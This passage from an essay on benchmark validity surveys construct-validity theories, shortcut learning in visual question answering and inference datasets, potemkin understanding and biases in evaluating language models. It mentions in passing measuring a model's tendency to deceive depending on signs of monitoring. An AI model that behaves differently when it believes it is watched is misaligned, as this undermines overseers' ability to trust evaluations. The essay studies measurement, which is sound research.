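The method can also give rough numbers. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity, so creativity can account for at most 84%. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, creativity might account for at least $0.60^2 = 36\%$.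 This lower figure is tentative because the test and the problem might share something irrelevant to creativity.

A benchmark designer who accepts this account has to publish the network in enough detail for others to reject it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two researchers studying aggressiveness. One counts only open attacks, and the other includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence could convince one that a test is valid and the other that it is not. The network does not have to be complete. In psychology it is usually vague, which makes the construct equally vague.

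Critics doubt that a set of correlations can identify a construct, since several constructs might fit the same pattern. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. He wants researchers to start doing what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, whereas *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues for moving away from these networks and evaluating scientific theories by how well they explain.

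### Conclusions that the evidence supports

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and Michael Kane, in work up to 2013, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test score and the uses they make of it, rather than of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had hinted at this inferential account when they wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not a test.

For example, a hospital might choose a model to summarise patients' notes because it scored well on a medical exam. The hospital is assuming that the model would score similarly on other exam questions, that models with more medical knowledge write better summaries, and that the remaining mistakes are tolerable. The inferential account requires evidence for each assumption. Several proposals for documenting AI benchmarks follow Kane because the same score could be good evidence for one use and poor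 evidence for another. Another advantage of the account is that nobody needs to decide whether a model really has medical understanding.

*The End of Construct Validity* argues that treating validity as a property of interpretations has absurd consequences. If the evidence supported interpreting a test as measuring nothing, that interpretation would have high construct validity. Early chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If they had good evidence at the time, their interpretations of phlogiston measurements were valid until the theory was overturned.

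A defender could accept the phlogiston example and say that a conclusion can be well supported and still false. That is reasonable, but "well supported" is not what most people mean when they say that a test measures something. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. Better instruments would not have helped with phlogiston, because the construct itself was the problem.

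### An attribute that produces the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this account, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and researchers should study how the attribute produces the score.

Correlations between benchmarks may not be enough to show what a benchmark measures. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench, made up of multiple-choice questions that even experts find hard. Its designers say that it measures general intelligence, and that models with high scores on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. But if the designers of the other benchmarks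 were wrong about what those measure, the correlation counts against IntelliBench. All the benchmarks might reflect little more than a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Defining machine intelligence as computing power would solve the problem, but readers would still take "intelligence" in its usual sense.

To meet the causal standard, a benchmark designer would have to show that a change in the ability changes the score. This work has been slow in psychology. Sühr and colleagues describe how researchers proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory, for information they are currently using, in addition to a short-term memory. Researchers did not have good evidence that the two are connected but distinct until about 1999. AI researchers have an advantage because they can alter a model's training data, parameters or prompt and see whether the scores change as their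 theory predicts. They can also repeat a test as often as they like without the model remembering the last attempt.

The condition that the attribute must exist is harder to apply. A model may behave as people do when they reason, but it is unclear what else would have to be true for the model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. A designer who cannot say what else is required cannot show that a benchmark meets the condition.

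### How performance changes as conditions change

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. On a dispositional account, a model's capability is likewise a matter of what the model would do in a range of situations, most of which will never arise.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt format and a way of sampling answers, the model's output must be reliably correct when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. "Trying" is only shorthand for this explanation and does not imply that the model has a will.

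They illustrate the idea with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may make mistakes in bad light, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt may still have the capability. But if Kevin has only memorised the correct label for every vase in the test, his perfect score is not evidence that he can detect forgeries.

Researchers can test whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input and observing the output. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct, but it will still answer 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, while a model that is adding will answer 58. Rewording the question, for instance from "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", should not change the answer of a model that is adding. A benchmark therefore needs some variants of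 its items that should change the answer and some that should not. Researchers discard the outputs that fail this check and measure success on the rest.

The check has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin point out. It cannot separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in every situation, and they suspect that understanding language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair. In translation, almost any change to the text changes the correct output, so it is hard to find harmless variants. If a model tries on only a few items, its success on those items is little evidence that it has the capability.

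Their definition also implies, unexpectedly, that the model that is right on 60% of its attempts already has the capability. If the model answers the same question a hundred times, its most common answer will nearly always be correct. The way of sampling answers is a background condition, so the model succeeds reliably under at least one such condition. A user who sees only one answer may find this unhelpful. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin allow narrower claims about what a model can do in a particular setting, where most of the conditions are fixed.

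In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a capability by finding how performance changes as tasks become more demanding, much as an engineer measures how fragile something is by finding the force at which it breaks. They write this as a function $p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$, where $v$ is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer, $\pi$ represents the features of the task that affect it, and $\theta$ represents the properties of the system. They use the same notation for propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, but there $\pi$ contains incentives, such as signs that somebody is monitoring the system.

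An average score doesn't show this function. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of arithmetic problems that take one step, two steps and so on up to eight. One model solves every problem of up to five steps and none of the longer ones, while another solves 62.5% of the problems at every length. Both score 62.5%, but only the first is safe to use for short calculations. Voudouris and colleagues compare benchmark averages to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight things into it, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, and counting how many react. If five react, the temperature is reported as 62.5%. Hotter tea would usually get a higher score, but the score also depends on which objects were used.

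They ask a benchmark designer to do four things. The designer must first define the system being tested, since a model behind a safety filter behaves differently from the same model without one. The designer then needs a hypothesis about which features make a task hard, and a way to measure those features without looking at how models perform. For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how often digits carry over. Finally, the designer varies these features systematically and records how often the system succeeds.

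The weak point is the hypothesis about difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models. They regard finding out as the main scientific task, and note that early thermometer makers made progress with wrong theories of heat because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. Until there is a better theory, any prediction about tasks harder than those in the test is a guess. What people find hard is a poor guide to what is hard for models, since models that answer expert questions still make mistakes when counting coffee mugs.

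### Freiesleben's case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the nomological, inferential and causal accounts and argues that research on language models should adopt the nomological one. He rejects the causal account because it requires researchers to show that capabilities exist inside a model. He considers three ways the account's supporters might respond.

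Supporters of the causal account could point to research that looks inside models for the mechanisms behind their behaviour. Researchers have found such mechanisms for fairly narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, but Freiesleben thinks they have not yet done so convincingly for anything as complex as reasoning. Supporters could also conclude that nobody should speak of models as having capabilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because people find the language useful for describing and predicting what models do. Or supporters could equate a capability with the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one kind of task does not cause its behaviour on another, so only statistical relations would remain, and the causal account would turn into the nomological one.

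Freiesleben objects that the inferential account gives researchers little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need support from a nomological network. An inferentialist could therefore reply that the two accounts complement each other, and Freiesleben largely agrees, citing Hood (2009), *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, for this view. He expects the inferential account to matter more once people turn to the legal and ethical consequences of scores, but he thinks researchers should first deal with their current disagreement about what their constructs mean.

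Freiesleben responds to the objection that correlations cannot pin down a construct by arguing that psychologists' networks of correlations have been too simple. It is hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests, while a language model can take hundreds. This is a good practical point, although the larger network would still consist only of correlations. Freiesleben accepts that agreement between theory and scores does not prove a causal connection. But he says that if capabilities do have causes inside the model, those causes should produce systematic correlations, so the absence of such correlations still counts against a benchmark.

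He then sets out a design procedure in four steps and applies it to reasoning:

1. Define the network. For reasoning he uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities with three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a logical syllogism, make up broad capabilities, such as reasoning. A general factor explains why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. His example network has reasoning scores rising with working memory and independent of emotional intelligence.
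2. Build a benchmark for each task. One item might ask for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items should represent the task, two separate benchmarks for the same task should agree, and where people use a score to predict something practical, such as how well a model fills in tax forms, the prediction should hold.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for each capability, compute it for all the models on a leaderboard, and check whether the correlations match the network.
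4. Where they do not match, revise the benchmarks or the network.

The procedure rules out the common practice of writing a set of difficult questions and calling it a reasoning benchmark. Freiesleben warns that such a benchmark can easily miss part of the construct.

But the discriminant check will be hard to pass, because larger models with more training tend to do better on most tests. Scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence will probably rise together across a leaderboard even if the two have nothing else in common. Researchers would have to control for the computing power used to train each model before drawing strong conclusions from the correlations. Freiesleben also leaves the dispositional account out of his comparison. It is a serious competitor because it does not require researchers to find reasoning inside the model, and because it uses evidence that his correlations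 do not provide about what happens when someone deliberately changes the task.

### When scores contradict the theory

Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would conflict with the network. The explanation is unclear. The reasoning benchmark may contain questions the models have seen before. The working-memory benchmark may be unsuitable, because it was designed for people, who must hold digits in their heads, and it is unclear what it measures in a system that can reread its prompt. Or both benchmarks may be fine, and reasoning may depend less on working memory in language models than in people.

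Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A hypothesis leads to a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, such as those about the measuring instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone does not show which.

In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that the problem could lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment. They advised weighing the other evidence for each. If a theory has held up in many different studies, a new test that contradicts it is probably at fault, but a well-established test can cast doubt on a theory. Researchers who revise the test or the theory must then collect new data, because anyone can adjust a theory to fit existing results. People who only want to use the test should stop relying on it until researchers have resolved the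 problem.

Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. He also points out that changing the network changes the meaning of the construct. Two groups that revise their networks differently will no longer mean the same thing by "reasoning", even if both still use the word.

His advice is sensible for a poorly made benchmark, but it is risky when combined with a theory of human abilities. If researchers rebuild a benchmark whenever the results contradict the theory, they may end up keeping only the benchmarks on which models resemble people. Testing new models might not reveal the mistake, because the rebuilt benchmark could produce the same resemblance in them. Evidence that does not depend on the theory is more useful, such as an audit showing that many reference answers are wrong or that the questions appeared in the training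 data.

### Human theories and AI systems

Freiesleben knows that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people and may not fit language models. He starts from it because it is well developed and because readers will understand "reasoning" in a model as they do in a person. If a developer announces that a model reasons well, people will expect it to have the related abilities of a person who reasons well. A network based on human psychology at least tests that expectation.

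Sühr and colleagues object to giving human tests to AI systems and interpreting the scores as one would for a person, a practice that often accompanies such thinking. They compare it with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot is dead. In their view, a psychological test is more than its questions, because its designers chose the items and worked out the scoring from the answers of a particular population.

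The condition they want researchers to check is measurement invariance. A simple model of a person's answer to item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi$ is the person's level of the trait, $\alpha_i$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, and $\lambda_i$, the factor loading, is how strongly the trait affects the answer. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If the loadings differ, the same score may mean different things in the two groups.

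Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, this item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait explained about 36% of the variation in the answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%. The item did not load strongly on any of the other four traits either.

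This result is limited evidence. The human data capture differences between people, whereas the GPT-4 data capture differences between repeated runs of one model, and there is little reason to expect random variation between runs to follow the structure of human personality. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, and report that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to play different people, did not produce invariance either. The experiment still shows that researchers cannot simply assume invariance, but it tested personality, and an ability test might give a different result.

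Their criticism of average scores is more convincing. Some researchers have concluded that models have human-like personalities because their average scores are close to people's. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages on the five traits range from about 2.9 to 3.7. Such questionnaires reverse the scoring for some items, so a respondent who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 on some and 1 on others, and ends up near 3. A model could therefore look human by giving the same answer to every item.

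*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes a problem with ability tests. Developers can study the kinds of puzzle in a human intelligence test, work out the solution themselves and write it into a program, as one did in the 1960s with a program for solving analogies. The program's high score then reflects its developer's intelligence. The paper recommends using the methods of psychological testing to build new tests for AI, rather than using existing human tests.

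Sühr and colleagues are closer to Freiesleben than their paper's title suggests. Freiesleben also does not want to reuse human tests, partly because models may have seen the questions in training. Sühr and colleagues accept that a claim about a trait with an obvious human counterpart, such as intelligence, has to make sense within the networks that psychologists have established for people. They still disagree about which constructs to start with. Sühr and colleagues would prefer to look for how models differ from one another and name new constructs for those differences. Anxiety might prove meaningless for a model, and other traits might appear that no person has.

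New constructs would avoid false comparisons with people, but at first nobody outside the field would know what a score on them meant. Human constructs are easier to understand but more likely to mislead. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a human theory as a hypothesis about models, provided researchers state beforehand which results would make them give it up. Someone who adopts the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory could say, for instance, that they will stop using it for language models if reasoning and working memory do not rise together across models of similar computing power.

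Such a study would also need a suitable sample of models, and nobody has settled what counts as one. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many are variants of a few pre-trained ones. Computing correlations across them is a little like testing a theory of human intelligence on several thousand members of a few large families. The dispositional approach largely avoids this problem because researchers can vary the tasks while keeping the system fixed, but they then need the theory of difficulty that Voudouris and colleagues say is missing.

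## Whether a high score requires the capability

However capability is defined, a score is evidence of a capability only if a system needs that capability to get the score. This is Schlangen's first premise, applied to models. Researchers have often tested it by working out what information the capability would have to use, removing that information from every item, and training or prompting a model on what is left. For example, answering a question about a picture should require the picture, and judging whether sentence B follows from sentence A should require both sentences.

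If a model without the information scores far above guessing, much of the original score did not require the capability. If the score collapses, the model was using the missing information, but possibly in the wrong way, so the collapse does not show that the score required the capability.

### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) tried to make the pictures necessary when they built the visual question answering dataset in *VQA*. They told the people writing the questions to stump an imaginary smart robot, and to ask only questions that nobody could answer without the image. They collected three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and ten answers to each question. A model's answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten people had given it.

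The group's best model scored 57.75%. A version without the photographs scored 50.39%, and answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66%. The photographs added about seven points overall, but only about two on yes/no questions.

People scored 83.30% with the photographs and 40.81% without them, on a slightly different part of the test data. So the model did better than people when neither had the photographs. People needed the photographs more than the model did, as Schlangen's giraffe example would suggest. Without them, the volunteers had only common sense, whereas the model had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same dataset and could learn which answers were usual.

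Agrawal and colleagues also asked people how old someone would have to be to answer each question, and estimated that their best model performed as well as a 4.74-year-old child. They warned that the ages were only people's impressions. A worse problem with the comparison is that a child of that age would answer by looking at the photograph, while the model may not have relied on it.

*Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) found an even larger effect on Visual7W, a dataset with four possible answers to each question. A fairly simple model that saw only the four answers chose correctly 52.9% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Adding the question raised its score to 58.5%, and adding the picture as well raised it to 67.1%, the best result at the time. With the picture and the answers but not the question, it scored 63.8%, still better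 than the 62.2% of the best earlier system.

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trace part of the problem in the 2015 dataset to how people wrote the questions. The question writers were looking at the photograph, and people seldom ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is".

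To repair the dataset, they gave workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original one. The workers picked a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that sees only the question has to give the same answer for both photographs, so it can be right about at most one of them. Goyal and colleagues then tested existing models on the old and new data, with training sets of similar size:

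| Accuracy (%) | Old training and test data | Old training data, new test data | New training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that sees only the question | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| Best model, with the picture | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| Gain from the picture | 12.2 | 12.8 | 14.6 |

The best model scored about six points lower on the new test than on the old one, and the question-only model scored about seven points lower. Most of the points the best model lost had probably come from the wording of the questions. It had been using the pictures, but they contributed much less to its score than a reader would have assumed. Their contribution grew a little when the model was trained on the new data, and it rose to 16 points with the full new training set, which was twice as large.

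### Inferences from half the evidence

Datasets for entailment had a similar fault. For SNLI, a 2015 dataset, researchers showed workers a photo's caption and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program on the workers' sentences without the captions, using only which words and pairs of words occurred in them. The program chose the right label out of three for 67.0% of SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the more varied dataset by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, it scored about 53%.

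The workers had left clues because they wrote quickly and fell into habits. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping. They also mentioned cats, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For a sentence that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors", and for one that might be true, they added a reason or purpose. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose sample caption described two dogs running through a field. The sample sentences said that there were animals outdoors and that some puppies were running to catch a stick.

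In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on sentence B alone for ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, made by rewriting sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the network scored 49.95%, no better than chance. But the best published system, which saw both sentences, scored 49.5%, so a benchmark can evidently pass this test and still provide no information about the models of its day.

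Poliak and colleagues also point out that success without sentence A is not always a fault. "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" is true whatever sentence comes before it. A system that labels it correctly from general knowledge is doing something people also do when they read, but it is not relating two sentences. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on which capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

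Gururangan and colleagues tested how much the better systems relied on such clues by splitting the test items into those their simple program had got right and those it had got wrong. The best system scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They conclude that the systems owed most of their success to the first group. That may be too harsh, because 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, so a system that ignored the clues might still score lower on it. Even so, the best system's score on the whole test, 86.5%, overstated how well it recognised entailment.

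Some shortcuts need both sentences, so removing sentence A cannot reveal them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "follows" whenever all the words of B appeared in A. Among the MultiNLI pairs with this overlap, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it. The rule fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". They generated 30,000 pairs with this kind of overlap. The rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gave the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest.

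Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. If the models had simply not known the answers, they would have made errors on both halves. Crowd workers scored 75% on one half and 77% on the other, so they found the sentences somewhat difficult but were not following the rule. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

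### Whether the dataset or the task is at fault

Schlangen holds that a successful shortcut discredits the dataset first, and the history of both tasks mostly supports this view. Goyal and colleagues kept the task of answering questions about pictures and changed the photographs. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in their test to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and most of the models then did very well on the test. Before that, BERT had given the wrong answer every time subject and object changed places, although other experiments had found that it could tell subjects from objects. It seems to have had the information it needed, but training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that information.

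The retrained models had not simply acquired the missing ability, though. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training data, BERT handled some of them well and others not at all. For example, it scored 0% on passive sentences from which B did follow, probably because B did not follow from any of the passives in its extra training, and it had learned that pattern as a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues expected a similar problem if people cleaned the old datasets by deleting easy items. If the contradictions containing "no" were removed, the word would appear mostly in the other two classes, and a model could learn that pattern instead.

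Some regularities are also hard to remove because they are true of the world. Workers could not find a second photograph for 22% of the questions in the old visual dataset. Sometimes the object was too small to appear in similar photographs, and sometimes the answer hardly ever varies. A photograph of a banana that isn't yellow is hard to find, and one of a woman flying is perhaps impossible. A critic could object to the task itself, since any natural collection of photographs will let a model guess that bananas are yellow. But the objection would apply only to these questions, which a designer could drop.

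McCoy and colleagues claim more broadly that any inference dataset written by crowd workers would lead a model to rely on overlapping words. Their criticism is of the collection method and leaves open whether linguists or programs could write better examples. Crowd workers could at least leave fewer clues within sentence B, since models that saw only B did poorly on a successor dataset, *Adversarial NLI* (2019).

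### Potemkin understanding

General-purpose models do not normally train on a benchmark's own training set, so they have less opportunity to learn the habits of its writers. Shortcuts still turn up in newer benchmarks. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by the AI researcher shash42, reports that a model can answer at least half of MMMU Pro without the images, although the benchmark is meant to test the combination of text and images. The post argues that such weaknesses matter even if current models are not exploiting them, because developers will look for the easiest way to raise a score once a benchmark becomes popular. It recommends that designers first train a model on their own benchmark and see what it learns.

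Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) look beyond faults in particular datasets in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, which is why an exam of a few dozen questions can show that a person understands a concept. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

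They write an interpretation of a concept as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$, which says of every relevant piece of text whether it is a valid use of the concept. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \implies f = f^*.$$

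A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. A language model might have an interpretation outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, answer the same questions correctly and still get others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They say that exams for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. But their own definitions require only that no model that misunderstands the concept can pass the exam, even if its misunderstanding is unlike any person's.

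The experiment used a definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples. The reported failure rate for judging whether a given example was genuine is 55%, but guessing counts as 100% on this scale, so the models were wrong on a little over a quarter of these questions. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

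These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may have quite different failure rates. A more lasting doubt is whether definitions should serve as the keystone. Plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then fail the exercises. If people can also define concepts they cannot use, a definition is a weak test of understanding for anybody, and the experiment does not show that models fail in ways that people don't. Some of the labels are also debatable. For psychology, the models had to judge whether Reddit posts showed particular biases, and experts could reasonably disagree about a post.

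The GPT-4o example is stranger than a student's failure because the model could state the rule and recognize that it had broken it. Mancoridis and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model's understanding of the concept is incoherent. A more generous reading might be that the model understands rhyme but has trouble producing it.

### Failing a test despite having the capability

Rathkopf and Millière (2026) defend the generous reading in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They argue that researchers are now careful about inferring ability from success but still careless about inferring inability from failure. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student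 who knows the material but panics performs badly despite being competent.

Rathkopf and Millière name two biases. One, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability, when something else may have caused it. Their main example comes from a 2024 study by Hu and Frank of whether models are sensitive to grammar. One method is to ask the model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, so some models that fail the explicit question are still sensitive to the grammatical difference. Answering a question about grammar takes more than sensitivity to grammar, and most children use grammar correctly for years before they could answer one.

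Comparisons with people can mislead in the same way. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback before the test. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The danger is that any failure can be explained away. Rathkopf and Millière call a demand auxiliary only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. An experiment can check the first condition, but the second depends on what the ability is supposed to include, so people with different theories may disagree about whether it is met.

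In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested models on puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Scrambling the alphabet removes a possible shortcut, familiarity with the usual order, but it also adds a demand. Giving the models a counting tool would help separate the two explanations. If they still failed, difficulty with counting would be a much less convincing explanation.

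Similar doubts apply to Mancoridis and colleagues' results. Completing a haiku, for instance, takes counting syllables as well as knowing what a haiku is. A model may also fail because it has to answer before it has done enough computation. Rathkopf and Millière cite evidence that the same model can fail at a task but succeed when allowed to write out more intermediate steps. This is unlikely to explain most of the potemkins, because DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did only slightly better than average at judging examples and worse than average at editing them.

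The other bias, which Rathkopf and Millière call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from a person. Suppose a network learns an algorithm for addition that no person uses, and the algorithm gives correct sums for numbers the network has never seen. In their view, the network can add. A giant table of memorised sums could not, because it would have no answer for a new pair of numbers. They would judge a mechanism by how general and flexible it is, and treat human abilities as a starting point for investigation.

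They recommend looking inside models as well as testing them, and research on small networks shows why this might help. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method while it still held memorised answers, which kept its test score down until later training removed them. Someone who saw only the score would have had reason to think that the network had only memorised.

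### An audit for mechanisms

Kalaitzidis, by contrast, wants benchmarks to detect how a system succeeds. According to Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, a benchmark is invalid if a system without the target mechanism can pass it, or if the benchmark cannot pick out a system that has the mechanism from systems that succeed by other routes. He proposes an audit in four steps:

1. State the capability that somebody claims for a system.
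2. Find the theoretical assumptions about what this capability requires.
3. Derive what the system and its environment would have to be like if those assumptions were true.
4. Check whether the proposed tests could tell such a system from one that succeeds in a simpler way.

He applies the audit to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously, without people organising their training. They suggest two overall tests. One compares how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task. The other measures how many hours of exposure a system needs to acquire language as well as a child does.

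One tradition they draw on is cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control by feedback. Kalaitzidis argues that, on the cybernetic account, a learner corrects its errors in real time as its surroundings respond to what it does. A system with fixed parameters might also need few attempts at a new task, but only because its earlier training had covered something similar, so counting attempts would not distinguish the two. He suggests interrupting the feedback during the test and measuring whether the learning changes. If a system improves just as fast without feedback, it was not learning from the feedback. This test extends the familiar method of removing information to the process of learning.

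The suggestion is good, but the audit is less fair to the rest of the proposal. A limit on hours of exposure already excludes a system that learns language from far more text than any child hears, provided the testers count all its training. Kalaitzidis also judges the proposal by theories that its proposers may only have borrowed from. He derives further requirements from sociocultural and ecological theories of learning, but a benchmark designer who accepted those theories would have nothing to measure, because, as he concedes, they rule out extracting competence from its context.

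He has applied the audit to one proposal and has not run an experiment. He accepts that it produces only candidate tests, which others would have to validate, and that it works only for claims about mechanisms. He says it would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as its tests, but nobody can make that comparison until someone builds the tests. His expectation that independent researchers would reach similar results is harder to refute, because he counts disagreement between them as a finding rather than a defect.

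Kalaitzidis also makes a historical claim, that the target capability itself changes over time. On this account, researchers build systems to do well on a benchmark, come to think of the capability as whatever these systems do, and then have no independent idea of it with which to criticise the benchmark. The field would then become operationalist without having decided to. This goes further than Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Goodhart's law assumes that the thing being measured stays fixed.

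Kalaitzidis describes how this could happen but does not measure whether it has, and the two older cases count against it as a general rule. The paper that introduced visual question answering already reported the score of a model that was not shown the pictures, and a repaired dataset followed within about two years. Researchers discovered the clues in SNLI about three years after its release. In both cases, researchers had kept an idea of the task that did not come from the dataset, and they used it to decide what to remove. For "reasoning" and "autonomous learning", it is less obvious what to remove, so his worry is more plausible there.

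### When a different route is a shortcut

Rathkopf and Millière would accept an unfamiliar mechanism that Kalaitzidis's audit might reject, but they disagree less than this suggests, because both expect a mere imitation to fail somewhere. The table of memorised sums fails on new numbers, and Kalaitzidis expects a system that only approximates a capability to break down outside the conditions it was built for. A difference in mechanism therefore matters to users if the two mechanisms would give different results under conditions the developers claim the system can handle. Saying "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" fails when people ask about things that aren't there, while an unusual but general method of addition has no comparable weakness.

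Whether a method counts as a shortcut can therefore depend on the claim the score is used to support. PostTrainBench, which shash42 discusses, gives an AI agent ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model. The best agents mostly do this by training the small model on a stronger model's worked answers. That would satisfy an engineer who wants a better small model. But people also use the benchmark to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. The method doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest, because there is no better model to copy.

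Generality is a matter of degree, even in people. Most people can add, but not reliably with twenty-digit numbers. To judge whether a model has a capability, a designer first has to decide how far the capability should extend, preferably before seeing the results. Otherwise critics can always find a harder case that the model fails, which its defenders can always dismiss as unfair.

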